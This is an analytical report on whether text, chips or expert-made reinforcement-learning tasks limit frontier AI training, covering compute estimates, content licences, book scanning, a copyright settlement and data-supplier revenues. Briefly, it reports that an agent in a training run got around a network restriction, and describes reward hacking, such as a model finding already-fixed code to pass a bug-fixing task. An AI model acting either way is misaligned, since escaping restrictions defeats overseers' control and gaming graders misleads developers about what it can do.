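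Even the lowest total is about three times tmychow's figure for GPT-4.5, so Epoch AI's prediction was probably right. A year after the actual GPT-5, Astra also seems to have reached roughly the 10²⁷ FLOP that Transformer had calculated for a GPT-5 that followed the old pattern. But this return to growth was modest. If the largest runs had kept growing fivefold each year after Grok 4, they would have reached about 3.3×10²⁷ FLOP by September 2026, two to four times these totals.

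### Prices and the other developers

Prices are another clue to the size of a model, because larger ones cost more to run. In dollars per million tokens, the list prices were:

| Model | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | $75 | $150 |
| GPT-5.4 | $2.50 | $15 |
| GPT-5.5 | $5 | $30 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | $25 | $125 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $50 |

OpenAI doubled its price with GPT-5.5 and raised it again with Astra (InfoCity, *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). Anthropic charged five times as much for Mythos Preview as for Claude Opus 4.7. These prices suggest that both companies had begun to sell larger models, but a price also reflects what customers will pay. Anthropic already had too few chips to serve its customers in spring 2026, so it had reason to charge a high price for Mythos whatever the model's size.

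Astra is not necessarily a smaller model than GPT-4.5, though its price is far lower. Nvidia's new server racks hold about nine times as much fast memory as an eight-chip server of the same generation, which makes very large models cheaper to run. A developer that put off large models until these racks arrived may have been waiting for hardware to run them as well as to train them.

The evidence for the other developers is thinner. Anthropic has not published the training compute of Mythos. Google does not publish its compute either, and Epoch AI said in 2025 that it had no compute estimates for the Gemini family. Google's staff have said that they improved pre-training for Gemini 3, but they could have done so without a larger run, by improving the data or the model's design. Musk wrote in April 2026 that seven models were in training on Colossus 2, and mentioned sizes of 6 trillion and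 10 trillion parameters. If he was right, xAI had returned to large models too, although model size alone is not enough to work out how much text or compute it planned to use.

The better-returns account predicts OpenAI's return to larger runs, but a hardware shortage would have produced much the same sequence. Stargate's chips had recently become available, and McGrew had said that the next large run would have to wait for a new data center. The two accounts differ mainly over 2025. By the end of that year OpenAI had more than enough chips for a run twice the size of Grok 4's, but they were spread over several sites. Brockman told Stratechery that the company was "so compute bottlenecked" that it had to drop whole products, including its video generator, Sora. But he was explaining a choice between products, and OpenAI still found 100,000 GPUs for Astra.

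A general shortage of text is less consistent with the return. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP needs about 58 trillion tokens at 20 tokens per parameter, or 115 trillion for a sparse model at 80 tokens per parameter. Both figures are well below the central estimate of the usable stock. OpenAI could probably have found that much text, though perhaps not of the quality it wanted. It has not disclosed how much of Astra's training text was human-written, so it may have used synthetic text to make up part of a shortfall.

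### The training pauses of August and September 2026

OpenAI interrupted its training twice for safety reasons in 2026, which makes its recent choices harder to interpret. According to *GPT 6*, it paused Astra's RL from August 14 to August 28, after pre-training had probably ended. Comparing pre-training with RL over that summer would therefore show less RL than OpenAI had planned, which could be mistaken for a fall in the returns to RL.

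The September pause was broader. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI said it was stopping other training of its most capable models after an agent in a training run got around a network restriction. A pause like this delays new models even when text, chips and money are all available. It also lowers the returns from RL, because a developer that must add safeguards before resuming RL spends more on each improvement.

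Developers kept releasing new versions. By mid-November, Epoch AI had tested GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 on tasks from its own work. Neither model's developer has published the training compute, and a new version can come from more RL on an existing base model as easily as from a new pre-training run.

The next large run should be more informative. Huang has spoken of 400,000 GPUs for OpenAI's next model, four times as many as for Astra, although he sells the chips and gave no date. If OpenAI used all of them for pre-training for as long as it trained Astra, it would need roughly 100 to 150 trillion tokens at 20 tokens per parameter. That is at least as much as the low end of the estimated stock, so a text shortage would be harder to hide. But if the run comes late or is smaller than that, outsiders will have to rule out safety delays before they can blame a lack of text.

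## What content licences, settlements and company purchases paid for

If OpenAI's next training run needs 100 trillion tokens or more, the company has good reason to look for text beyond the free web. Since 2024, AI developers have licensed newspapers and forums, bought and scanned printed books, settled a lawsuit by authors for $1.5 billion, and taken over companies that own data. These payments are evidence of a text shortage only if they were for training text, and a developer may instead pay a newspaper to show its articles in a chatbot's answers or to avoid a lawsuit.

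### Licenses from publishers and forums

Everything-PR's *Publisher AI Licensing Deals* (2026), a list that a public-relations firm compiled from press reports, covers more than 40 deals up to late November 2026. Only about one in five has a reported price, and in most cases the two parties have not both confirmed the terms. These are the main deals and the newest ones:

| Date | Buyer and seller | Reported price | Training rights | Live use in answers |
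|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Google, Reddit | About $60 million a year | Yes | Yes, in search |
| May 2024 | OpenAI, News Corp | Over $250 million for five years | Yes | Yes |
| April 2025 | OpenAI, *Washington Post* | Not disclosed | Not mentioned | Yes |
| May 2025 | Amazon, *New York Times* | $20 to $25 million a year | Yes | Yes |
| December 2025 | Meta, CNN, Fox News and others | Not disclosed | Unclear | Yes |
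| March 2026 | Meta, News Corp | Up to $50 million a year for at least three years | Yes, for archives | Yes, for current articles |
| September 2026 | OpenAI, publisher of the *Times of India* | About $5 million a year, unconfirmed | Not reported | Not reported |
| October 2026 | Google, CNN | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Yes, in experimental features |
| November 2026 | OpenAI, Groupe Figaro | Not disclosed | Not reported | Not reported |
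| November 2026 | Anthropic, Associated Press | Not known, deal unconfirmed | Not reported | Yes, for election results |
| November 2026 | Meta, Condé Nast | Not known, deal unconfirmed | Not known | Not known |

The sums are small next to what developers spend on computing. The annual prices that Everything-PR lists for deals with AI developers add up to about $216 million, as much as Anthropic spent on compute in two days of the third quarter of 2026. But the published deals may be a small part of the market. A former Meta dealmaker quoted in Media and the Machine's *AI Content Licensing Deals* (2026) thinks there could be 50 to 100 private deals for every public one. Exame (2026), a Brazilian business magazine, put data at up to 30% of the cost of training some advanced models but named no source.

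A deal's total price also doesn't show whether the text was expensive, because that depends on how much text the buyer got. Few sellers publish the size of their archives, but Reddit reported more than 1 billion posts and 16 billion comments when it prepared to sell shares in early 2024. If a post averages 100 tokens and a comment 50, that is about 900 billion tokens, and Google's payment for one year comes to $67 per million tokens. In the earlier example of a text-capped run, a million tokens of bulk text were worth $13 on average. Google also got new posts and the right to use them in search, so it paid less than $67 per million tokens for the archive itself.

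Newspapers cost far more per token. The *New York Times* has published more than ten million articles, or about 10 billion tokens if each has 1,000. Amazon's payment for one year comes to $2,000 to $2,500 per million tokens. News articles may well be better training text than the average web page, but it is hard to believe they are more than 150 times better. News Corp would have to supply about 19 trillion tokens, or 19 billion articles, to bring OpenAI's $250 million down to $13 per million tokens. That $250 million includes credits for OpenAI's technology, according to Media and the Machine's *The 7 Deal Points of AI Content Licensing Agreements*, so OpenAI paid less in cash.

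A few deals were for training alone. According to *Major AI Training Data Deals (2020–2025)*, an online dataset, an undisclosed developer paid the academic publisher Wiley $23 million for text to train a language model. Shutterstock reportedly earned more than $100 million by selling images and video to several developers. These sales are better evidence of demand for data than the newspaper deals, although images cannot replace text in training a language model.

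### Live answers and legal risk

Most of the money paid to newspapers seems to buy something other than bulk training text. Media and the Machine found that training rights and archives were central to the early deals, but live use has since become more important. Digiday's *A timeline of the major deals between publishers and AI tech companies* describes the *Washington Post*'s 2025 agreement with OpenAI as covering summaries, quotes and links, and does not mention training. CNN would not tell TheWrap whether Google could train on its journalism (*CNN Strikes Multiyear AI Content Deal With Google*).

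A chatbot needs current articles to answer questions about yesterday's election, however much old text its developer has. In Digiday's *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta*, the publishing consultant David Buttle called live use the "acute issue" for publishers. He thought Condé Nast's product journalism could help Meta's assistant with shopping questions. Amazon has also licensed content for its Alexa+ voice assistant and its shopping assistant, according to Digiday's *Publishers rate Big Tech’s AI licensing deals*. Several newer contracts pay publishers according to how often an AI product uses their articles, which suits a search service better than the purchase of an archive for training.

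OpenAI's choice of partners fits the same explanation. Madhav Chinnappa, who used to work on Google's partnerships with publishers, said in the Reuters Institute's *When it comes to AI companies* that OpenAI appeared to sign one publisher per country, usually the largest. A company short of French or Spanish text would also want the second and third largest archives. A deal with one well-known newspaper is enough to give a chatbot reliable news in a country, and it also removes the risk of a lawsuit from the local publisher best able to sue. OpenAI has since signed two groups each in India and France, so the pattern has exceptions.

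Developers also pay to reduce their legal risk. News Corp licenses its articles to OpenAI and Meta while suing Perplexity and Brave, which run AI search services. Its chief executive, Robert Thomson, told CNBC in November 2026 that News Corp would try to get AI companies to pay, and that otherwise "we'll sue you". The Brazilian newspaper *Folha de S.Paulo* sued OpenAI in August 2025 and ended the case nine months later with a commercial agreement. Matt Rogerson, who directs public policy at the *Financial Times*, said in Digiday's *‘The net is tightening’ on AI scraping* that he expected large technology companies to change their stance on licensing to avoid future legal risk. His newspaper sells such licences, so he has an interest in saying this, but the *Folha* settlement is one example.

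Developers still want some archives. Meta's agreement with News Corp lets Meta train on old articles, according to The Decoder's *Meta signs multi-year AI deal with News Corp*. After Meta's first round of deals, an unnamed publishing executive told Digiday that there were still plenty of training deals to make. Publishers have begun to block AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, which can make a developer pay for articles it once collected for free, even though the world has no less text than before.

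### Anthropic's printed books

Anthropic's book buying is much better evidence of demand for training text, because we can check it against internal documents that were not written to impress investors or customers. Those documents came into court when authors sued the company.

Anthropic first acquired books by downloading more than seven million copies from three pirate libraries in 2021 and 2022, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025). It could have bought books, but Dario Amodei wanted to avoid the "legal/practice/business slog". As it trained successive models, Anthropic became convinced that books were the most cost-effective way to build a world-class model, but it also became less comfortable using pirated copies. In February 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, and asked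 him to get "all the books in the world".

Turvey sent major publishers an email or two about licenses, then let the talks lapse. Turvey's team at Anthropic instead bought millions of printed books, many of them used. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. A planning document for the work, which it called Project Panama, included the line "We don't want it to be known that we are working on this," according to a *Washington Post* account quoted in *Inside an AI Start-Up’s Plan to Scan and Dispose of Millions* (Price, 2026). Anthropic's proposal to scanning companies called for 500,000 to two million books in six months, according to Literary Hub.

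Anthropic spent tens of millions of dollars on millions of books within about a year, according to a newspaper report quoted in beSpacific's *Inside an AI start-up’s plan to scan and dispose of millions*. The exact totals are not public. If it paid $30 million for two million books, each book cost $15. At about 100,000 to 150,000 tokens per book, that would be $100 to $150 per million tokens, about ten times the benchmark for bulk text. Anthropic bought the books without pressure from a court. It planned to keep every scan forever, so it could spread the cost over several models.

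The books were valuable more for their quality than their volume. Two million of them hold 200 to 300 billion tokens, less than 1% of the 41 trillion that a run the size of Grok 4's calls for. Judge William Alsup wrote that Anthropic prized books for well-organized facts, good stories and writing "an editor would approve of". His account is partly the suing authors' version, because Anthropic had asked him to rule without a trial, which required him to resolve factual doubts in the authors' favor.

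Alsup also said that without the books, Anthropic could have hired writers to produce good examples, paid engineers to improve bad ones, or used more electricity for extra rounds of training. Anthropic was choosing between text, labor and computing much as the equal-gain rule predicts, and its choice of books shows that at that point good text improved the models more per dollar.

Anthropic did not need all the text it bought, at least at first. The court record shows that it trained two models on different selections of scanned books, each only a fraction of the collection. Its engineers tested the effect of using more books, fewer books or different ones. A company very short of text would probably have trained on nearly everything. But the record is incomplete, because Anthropic took back a spreadsheet that listed what its training sets contained.

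### What the court allowed

American copyright law permits some copying without permission, known as fair use. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the market for the work. Alsup applied this test separately to three kinds of copying in June 2025:

- Training language models on the books was fair use, because the purpose was very different from that of a book and the authors did not claim that Claude reproduced their works for users.
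- Scanning purchased books was fair use, because each digital copy replaced a paper one that Anthropic had destroyed, and it did not pass the scans on to anyone else.
- Keeping pirated books in a permanent library was not fair use, even if Anthropic later trained on some of them or bought the same titles.

The authors also argued that training on their works without payment would deprive them of a market for training licences. Alsup accepted that such a market could develop, but held that copyright law did not entitle authors to the revenue from it.

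Under this ruling, a developer can lawfully train on a book for the price of a used copy and a scan. Some developers have paid much more. Alsup noted that another large technology company had reached an agreement with a major publisher, probably a reference to Microsoft and HarperCollins. In late 2024 HarperCollins offered authors $2,500 a book for a three-year training license and kept the same amount itself. At $5,000 a book, the buyer paid $33,000 to $50,000 per million tokens. A used copy and a scan would have supplied the same words for about $15, so nearly all of the price was for permission. But the deal came before Alsup's ruling, so the buyer could not be sure that training on a used copy was legal.

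### The $1.5 billion settlement

The ruling left Anthropic facing a trial over the pirated library. In August 2025 it agreed to pay the copyright owners $1.5 billion, and the US District Court for the Northern District of California approved the settlement on July 20, 2026, in its *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). The payment covers 482,460 books, at about $3,000 each. The books hold 48 to 72 billion tokens in total, so the settlement comes to $20,000 to $30,000 per million tokens. At the benchmark price for bulk text, all of those tokens would be worth less than $1 million.

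The $1.5 billion settlement doesn't show how much Anthropic was willing to pay for text, because a careful company would have paid it to remove the legal risk even if it never wanted to train on another book. The law sets damages per work, from $750 for ordinary infringement up to $150,000 for deliberate infringement, whatever the book's length or quality. At $150,000 per work, Anthropic could have owed $72 billion, when investors valued the whole company at $183 billion. The settlement was about 2% of the $72 billion.

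The list of works also depended on paperwork. A book qualified only if it had a standard identification number and its owner had registered it with the US Copyright Office in time. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million copies, including duplicates, but it paid nothing under the settlement for unregistered books, however much they had helped its models.

The settlement also gave Anthropic no right to use the books in the future. The authors gave up claims over past downloading, copying and training, but kept any claims about Claude's output and about Anthropic's conduct from August 25, 2025 onward. Anthropic agreed to destroy the pirated files. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reported that several people had appealed against the settlement. Even if it survives, it sets no precedent for other companies, as The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic’s $1.5bn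 book piracy settlement* pointed out. Their lawyers therefore still have reason to recommend licenses.

The estimates of what text cost range over more than three orders of magnitude:

| Payment | Amount of text | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Average value of bulk text in the capped-run example | 308 trillion tokens | $13 |
| Google to Reddit, one year | About 900 billion tokens | $67 |
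| Anthropic for used books, assuming $15 each | 100,000 to 150,000 tokens a book | $100 to $150 |
| Amazon to the *New York Times*, one year | About 10 billion tokens | $2,000 to $2,500 |
| Anthropic's settlement | 48 to 72 billion tokens | $20,000 to $30,000 |
| HarperCollins license, three years | 100,000 to 150,000 tokens a book | $33,000 to $50,000 |

A shortage of text should raise the price of used books and large forum archives, because their buyers pay mostly for the text itself. The prices above $1,000 depend much more on lawsuits, permissions and product features. A court ruling could raise or lower them steeply without any change in the supply of text.

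### Other buyers of printed books

Anthropic is no longer the only developer known to buy books in bulk. In August 2026, 404 Media reporters put a tracking device in a book order placed by an anonymous buyer. Their article, *We Tracked a Shipment of Rare Books*, traced the order to an Amazon warehouse in Las Vegas where staff cut up and scan books for AI training. According to Tech Brew, Amazon told the reporters only that it buys books "to help develop and improve" its products.

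In 404 Media's *Inside the Warehouse Where Amazon Scans and Destroys Books for AI Training*, a warehouse worker reported seeing 20 to 25 fast scanners, books from British libraries, German and Russian titles, and whole pallets of Japanese ones. Staff read the barcodes first to remove duplicates. This is one anonymous account, but the sorting suggests that Amazon wanted text it did not already have.

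Amazon seems to have wanted more than just the best writing. Booksellers noticed large orders for obscure titles, including a guide to a 1991 word processor. Some think AI companies are working through the list of ISBNs, because the large orders never included very rare books without one, according to a 404 Media report quoted by FlowingData. A company that buys books indiscriminately may have run out of better ones, or it may have found that judging each title costs more than the $15 or so it would save by skipping a poor one.

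It is uncertain how many other developers are doing this. Washington Monthly (2026) reported that 2077AI, a Singapore-based AI lab, told a Dutch bookseller that it planned a large order of books in several languages. The book-data company ISBNdb advertised bulk purchases of up to a million books for AI labs, but later said that it had never offered the service and that the page was only a market test. Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it buys books through regular commercial markets and does not acquire or destroy rare ones.

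Printed books could not relieve a general shortage of training data for long. Google estimated in 2010 that the world had about 130 million different books, which would hold 13 to 20 trillion tokens, less than half of what a training run the size of Grok 4's would need. At $15 each, they would cost about $2 billion, which is less than three weeks of Anthropic's compute spending in the third quarter of 2026, although many could not be found at that price. Books cost so little compared with chips that even a developer limited by hardware could buy every one it can find.

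### Companies that came with data

Developers have also bought companies, usually for much more than the data could be worth as bulk text. In June 2025, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which hired people to label and write training data. Meta said the two companies would produce more data together and that Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, would join its work on superintelligence. Meta could have kept buying data from Scale as a customer, and the price was about ten times Scale's 2024 sales. Meta was therefore probably paying largely for Wang and his colleagues, several of whom took leadership posts in its AI laboratory.

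Scale also knew what other developers were ordering. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reports that after the deal, several laboratories largely stopped using Scale because they didn't want Meta to see which data they most wanted. This shows that they considered their data orders valuable secrets. Losing their business also reduced what Meta got for its money, since much of Scale's business had depended on them.

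In March 2025 xAI merged with X, the social network. Elon Musk, who controlled both, said the merger would combine their data, models, computing, distribution and staff. But xAI was already training its models on X's posts, so it mainly gained secure control of the archive rather than new text. The companies valued X at $33 billion after debt. Even if X had held 100 trillion tokens of useful text, a third of Villalobos and colleagues' estimate of the total stock of public text, the archive would have been worth only about $1.3 billion at the benchmark price. Because Musk was on both sides of the deal, the $33 billion is not good evidence of what an independent buyer would have paid.

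SpaceX, which by then owned xAI, bought the coding-tool company Cursor in 2026. Cursor can observe which suggestions programmers accept, change or reject. Kourabi and Patel say that carefully selected data of this kind let Cursor train competitive models without a large laboratory's resources. But when the two companies announced a partnership in April, SpaceX emphasized Cursor's product and its access to software engineers, while Cursor said that a lack of computing power had held back its training. The deal therefore combined Cursor's valuable user data with SpaceX's spare chips, and it also brought SpaceX paying customers. OpenAI later announced that it would end Cursor's access to its models, so SpaceX may lose some of those customers and their data.

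Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, also in 2026, is the weakest evidence of a text shortage, because anyone could already download most of the models and datasets on Hugging Face's site, the main public one for sharing them. The Next Web reported that Nvidia promised to keep the site open. Nvidia makes most of its money from chips, so it benefits if developers who use the site choose models that run well on its hardware.

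Much smaller purchases may be better evidence. Kourabi and Patel believe that developers have bought defunct startups only for their private code, which they turn into programming tasks for RL. Public code yields fewer usable tasks than its volume suggests. One published method produced 21,336 from 450,000 proposed code changes on GitHub, a code-sharing site, a yield of about 5%. A failed startup has no customers or product worth having, so if Kourabi and Patel are right, the buyer paid for the data. But the data is used for RL, so a shortage of it would not limit pre-training.

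### Conversations, code and workplace records

AI companies can also get data from their own users without paying for it. In August 2025 Anthropic asked users of its consumer plans to let it train on their chats and coding sessions, with permission on by default. It also extended how long it keeps such data from 30 days to five years. Business customers were exempt. Anthropic had made privacy part of its appeal, so it took a commercial risk to get this data.

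Conversations with users are a large source of text. OpenAI said in July 2025 that people sent ChatGPT about 2.5 billion prompts a day. If prompts average 100 tokens, users write about 90 trillion tokens a year, nearly a third of the estimated stock of public text. Only a small part would be useful for pre-training, because many prompts are short, repetitive or private, and some users refuse permission. The record of what people ask models to do and when they are dissatisfied with the result is probably more valuable to developers, and it would be useful for RL even if public text were unlimited.

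Google seems to have left a source of this kind largely unused. It owns Docs, Sheets and Drive, and can see how hundreds of millions of people use them. Kourabi and Patel wrote in January 2026 that company politics was the main obstacle to training Gemini on that behavior. A severe shortage of such data would have given Google a strong reason to overcome that obstacle sooner.

In October 2026, Meta tried to change its business terms so that it could automatically collect content from websites linked to business accounts on Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Threads. Within days it removed the word "training" and limited the purpose to advertising and business products, according to Media News' *Nieoficjalnie*. Publishers still objected, and Meta suspended the change on November 5. It said its crawlers would work as before. That Meta dropped training so quickly suggests it did not consider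 those websites essential for its models.

Some developers also want records of how people work, which could be scarce even if books and web pages were plentiful. DePue expects these records to become the main shortage. *Wired* reported in January 2026 that OpenAI was asking contractors to upload real assignments from past jobs, so that it could compare its agents' work with people's. Reuters reported in April that Meta would record its US employees' mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes to train agents to use computers.

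### Deal terms that would show a text shortage

More detail about contracts would make it easier to work out what a buyer wanted. If developers published their terms, the following differences would be useful:

| Term | Short of text | Cautious about the law | In need of product content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Archives and unpublished text the buyer cannot get elsewhere | Text the buyer already has | New articles and live feeds |
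| Payment | By the amount of distinct text | A lump sum that ends past claims | By use, or a flat fee for access |
| Sellers | Anyone with enough good text | Owners able to sue | Well-known outlets in each market |
| Effect if courts allow free training | Price holds for text that is hard to get | Price falls | Price for live use holds |

Anthropic's and Amazon's book buying looks most like what a company short of text would do, since both wanted large numbers of distinct books. The settlement with authors matches what a legally cautious company would do almost exactly. Most newspaper deals since 2025 look like purchases of content for use in products, with some legal protection included, but this is less certain because the contracts are secret.

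Renewals will offer a better comparison than new deals, because the seller and most of the archive stay the same. OpenAI's agreement with Axel Springer, the German publisher of *Bild* and *Politico*, dates from December 2023 and was due to last three years at about $13 million a year. If OpenAI keeps only the live feed and pays a similar price, it probably never valued the archive much. If it pays much more for the right to train new models on the same articles, that would be stronger evidence of a text shortage, unless the legal risk had also risen.

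## Whether expert-made tasks have become the scarce input

AI developers now spend far more on material that experts make to order than on archives of existing text. Their published content licenses total about $216 million a year, while the companies that supply expert data take in several billion. Much of this money pays for RL tasks. The web doesn't have these tasks in quantities comparable to its text, so a developer could have plenty of text and chips and still be short of data.

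A Scale AI manager told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, that more than half of the company's training work involved RL by February 2026, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier.

### From commission to training

An RL task consists of an instruction to the model and a grader that scores the result. The model works in an RL environment, such as a copy of a website, which determines what actions it can take and their effects. In January 2026 Epoch AI published a study by Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at environment startups, smaller laboratories and leading developers.

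One of their examples asks the model to turn a long table of sales into a pivot table, a summary that shows revenue by region. Judging by their account and that of Kourabi and Patel, a task like this would go through roughly the following steps:

1. A developer wants its model to handle spreadsheets better and orders a few hundred tasks from a supplier.
2. Software engineers build a working copy of a spreadsheet program. This copy is the environment, and all the spreadsheet tasks can share it.
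3. A finance professional makes up the sales data, writes the instruction and produces the correct pivot table.
4. An engineer writes a grader that compares the model's table with the correct one.
5. Another expert solves the task without seeing the answer, to prove that it is possible. The supplier also looks for ways a model could get a high score without doing the work.
6. The developer has its model attempt the task dozens of times, and training strengthens the behavior in the successful attempts.
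7. Once the model succeeds about 70% of the time, the developer may drop the task and move on to harder ones.

The interviewees worried most about reward hacking, in which a model scores well without solving the task. For example, a model asked to fix a bug may find a later version of the code in which programmers have already fixed it. Suppliers have to revise a grader many times to close such loopholes.

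A task also has to be difficult but not impossible. The usual training methods compare several attempts at the same task, so the model learns nothing if they all fail or all succeed. Several interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2% or 3%. At 2%, a batch of 64 attempts has a 73% chance of at least one success. At 0.1%, the chance is 6%, so most of the computing would be wasted.

Many kinds of work have no single correct answer. For these, experts write a rubric, a list of criteria that another model uses to grade the attempt. In an OpenAI medical test, the rubric for a question about an unresponsive neighbor rewards advice to check for a pulse, find a defibrillator and perform CPR, and includes 16 other criteria. Dzieza and Field's *Feeding the machine* (2025), an article in The Verge, gives this example and reports that experts often spend ten hours or more on one rubric. People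 in the industry told Dzieza and Field that developers order tens to hundreds of thousands of rubrics for a training run.

Writing 100,000 rubrics at ten hours each takes a million hours, or a year's work for about 500 people. If the experts earn $100 an hour, their pay comes to $100 million. A leading developer can easily afford that, but it also has to find people who can check the work.

### Task prices and the computing behind each task

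Barber and Denain collected these prices, one of which came from Kourabi and Patel's firm, SemiAnalysis:

| Purchase | Price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000 |
| An especially complex programming task | $20,000, but rarely |
| A simple copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| A faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| Exclusive rights | Four to five times the non-exclusive price |

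The environment can add a lot to the cost of a task. A $20,000 website that supports 200 tasks adds $100 to each, while a $300,000 copy of Slack that supports 300 tasks adds $1,000. But environments last longer than tasks. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI has bought hundreds of website copies, which it can use again for later models. At $20,000 each, 300 copies would have cost only $6 million.

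The high price of exclusive rights may reflect the small number of buyers rather than a scarcity of tasks. According to Dzieza and Field, about five companies account for most of the spending on training data. A supplier that sells a task to only one of them gives up perhaps four other sales, so it would ask for four or five times the price even if tasks were plentiful. The premium does show that some developers will pay to keep useful tasks from their rivals.

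The price of a task is easier to judge beside the cost of training on it. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimated that cost for Mechanize, a company that sells RL tasks:

500,000 tokens per attempt × 64 attempts × $15 per million tokens × 5 uses = $2,400

The five uses are the different training runs and experiments in which a developer reuses the task. Two of the other numbers are open to question. Attempts at the hardest tasks averaged about 100,000 tokens when the estimate appeared in August 2025, which gives only $480. The estimate used 500,000 tokens on the assumption that attempts would keep growing fivefold a year.

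The $15 is what xAI charged customers for Grok 4's output, not what the computing cost. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned almost $7 in revenue for each dollar it spent on computing for paying customers. If xAI's margin was similar, the computing for each task would cost about $350. The higher figure, based on the $15 price, is the better estimate for a developer that has to turn customers away to train. A chip shortage therefore raises the value of a good task, because a bad one wastes computing that the developer could have sold.

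A lower estimate, from a discussion on the AI Alignment Forum, put the computing for a hard programming task at $10 to $1,000. Each attempt would cost $0.10 to $1, while Mechanize's figures imply $7.50. But the estimate's author also concluded that a developer could reasonably spend about as much on an environment as on the computing to train on it. A commenter, jsd, agreed and pointed to Mechanize's argument.

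If each task costs $200 to $2,000 and uses $2,400 of computing, the task makes up 8% to 45% of the combined cost. At $2,000, the shares are nearly equal, so under the equal-gain rule, 1% more tasks would improve the model about as much as 1% more computing for RL. At $200, 1% more computing would help about twelve times as much as 1% more tasks. If developers can buy as many good tasks as they want at these prices, neither result suggests that tasks are the main limit.

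Erdil and colleagues argue that developers should pay more per task as the computing gets more expensive, because cheap tasks would waste it. In 2025 they predicted that developers would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task, somewhat more than the usual prices five months later. Their company would benefit if customers accepted the argument, but the reasoning is sound wherever a better task teaches the model more.

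### Annual spending on expert data

Estimates of developers' spending on training data range from about $7 billion to more than $10 billion a year. Dzieza and Field reported rough estimates from investors and industry insiders of over $10 billion in 2025. In July 2026 DePue put spending with outside suppliers at about $7 billion a year, not counting the developers' own data teams. The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion over the year from September 2025 on RL environments, which are only one kind of training data.

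The suppliers' sales are a useful check on these totals. Press reports usually give a run rate, which is recent sales scaled up to a full year:

| Supplier | Run rate | Date | Earlier level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor | $2 billion | July 2026 | $1 billion four months before |
| Surge AI | About $1 billion | January 2026 | $1 billion to $1.2 billion in sales in 2024 |
| Handshake | Nearly $1 billion | 2026 | $550 million in January 2026 |
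| Micro1 | $500 million | 2026 | $100 million eight months before |
| Snorkel AI | Over $350 million | September 2026 | About $20 million a year before |

Mercor's figures come from Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*, Handshake's from The Information, Micro1's from Inc. Russia, and Snorkel's from Reuters' *Snorkel AI valued at $3.5 billion amid surging demand*. Surge's current rate is Kourabi and Patel's estimate, and the higher of its 2024 figures appears in Çelebi's *AI labs invest in RL environments for autonomous agents* (2025).

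These five add up to about $4.9 billion a year. Scale AI told Dzieza and Field that its data business brought in nine figures, or between $100 million and $1 billion. That would leave $1 billion to $2 billion of DePue's $7 billion for Turing, Labelbox and the dozens of startups that build environments, which seems plausible.

The Verge's total for 2025 is harder to reconcile with suppliers' sales. The Information's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reports that Mercor sold $614 million of services in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. Its 2025 sales were therefore about $360 million, although it had announced a run rate of $500 million that September. If Surge matched its 2024 sales and Scale met its reported target of $2 billion, the three largest suppliers sold about $3.5 billion in 2025. Smaller suppliers can hardly have sold the other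 $6.5 billion needed to reach The Verge's total.

The developers' own teams may explain part of the gap. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI is building a team to rely less on suppliers, and that xAI has hired its own tutors from the start. Barber and Denain also heard that developers were doing more of this work themselves, partly to keep their training priorities secret. But no developer has published the cost of its team, so the $10 billion figure could also be too high.

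Supplier sales overstate the leading developers' spending in other ways. Adding up sales counts some money twice because suppliers sell to one another, as when Scale asked Mercor for 1,200 software engineers in 2024. About 9% of Mercor's sales in the first half of 2026 came from customers that don't make foundation models. The six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data companies, according to a Forbes estimate in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*.

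The suppliers pay most of this money to their contractors. Mercor's contractors receive 60% to 70% of what it bills. Mercor's reported revenue is the full amount customers pay (SiliconANGLE, 2025), so it is the right figure for measuring what developers spend.

PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* describes internal OpenAI documents that forecast data costs of $500 million for one year and less in later years. By January 2026, Kourabi and Patel believed that OpenAI was spending more on data than Anthropic, which had discussed spending $1 billion on environments alone. If both reports are right, OpenAI greatly underestimated how much expert work RL would need.

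### Zhu and Kang's comparison with computing

Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, estimated that in 2024 human data cost about 3.1 times as much as the computing used to train leading models. They compared the combined revenues of major data suppliers, including Scale, Surge, Mercor and Labelbox, with the estimated computing cost of training that year's leading models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B.

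However, the suppliers' revenue in this ratio includes all their sales to all customers, such as data for experiments, unreleased models and self-driving cars. The computing cost covers only the final training runs of certain released models, as Zhu and Kang say in their footnotes. Final runs made up only 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024, so counting only those runs leaves out most compute spending.

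R&D compute is a better match for the suppliers' revenue than final training runs alone, because it also includes experiments and unreleased models. Scale and Surge reportedly took in about $2.1 billion in 2024, when Mercor was still small. If Zhu and Kang's total was close to $2.1 billion, their ratio implies about $670 million for the final runs. OpenAI alone spent about $5 billion on R&D compute that year. If final runs were as small a part of the other developers' R&D compute budgets as of OpenAI's, the developers in the comparison together would have spent about $7 billion on R&D compute.

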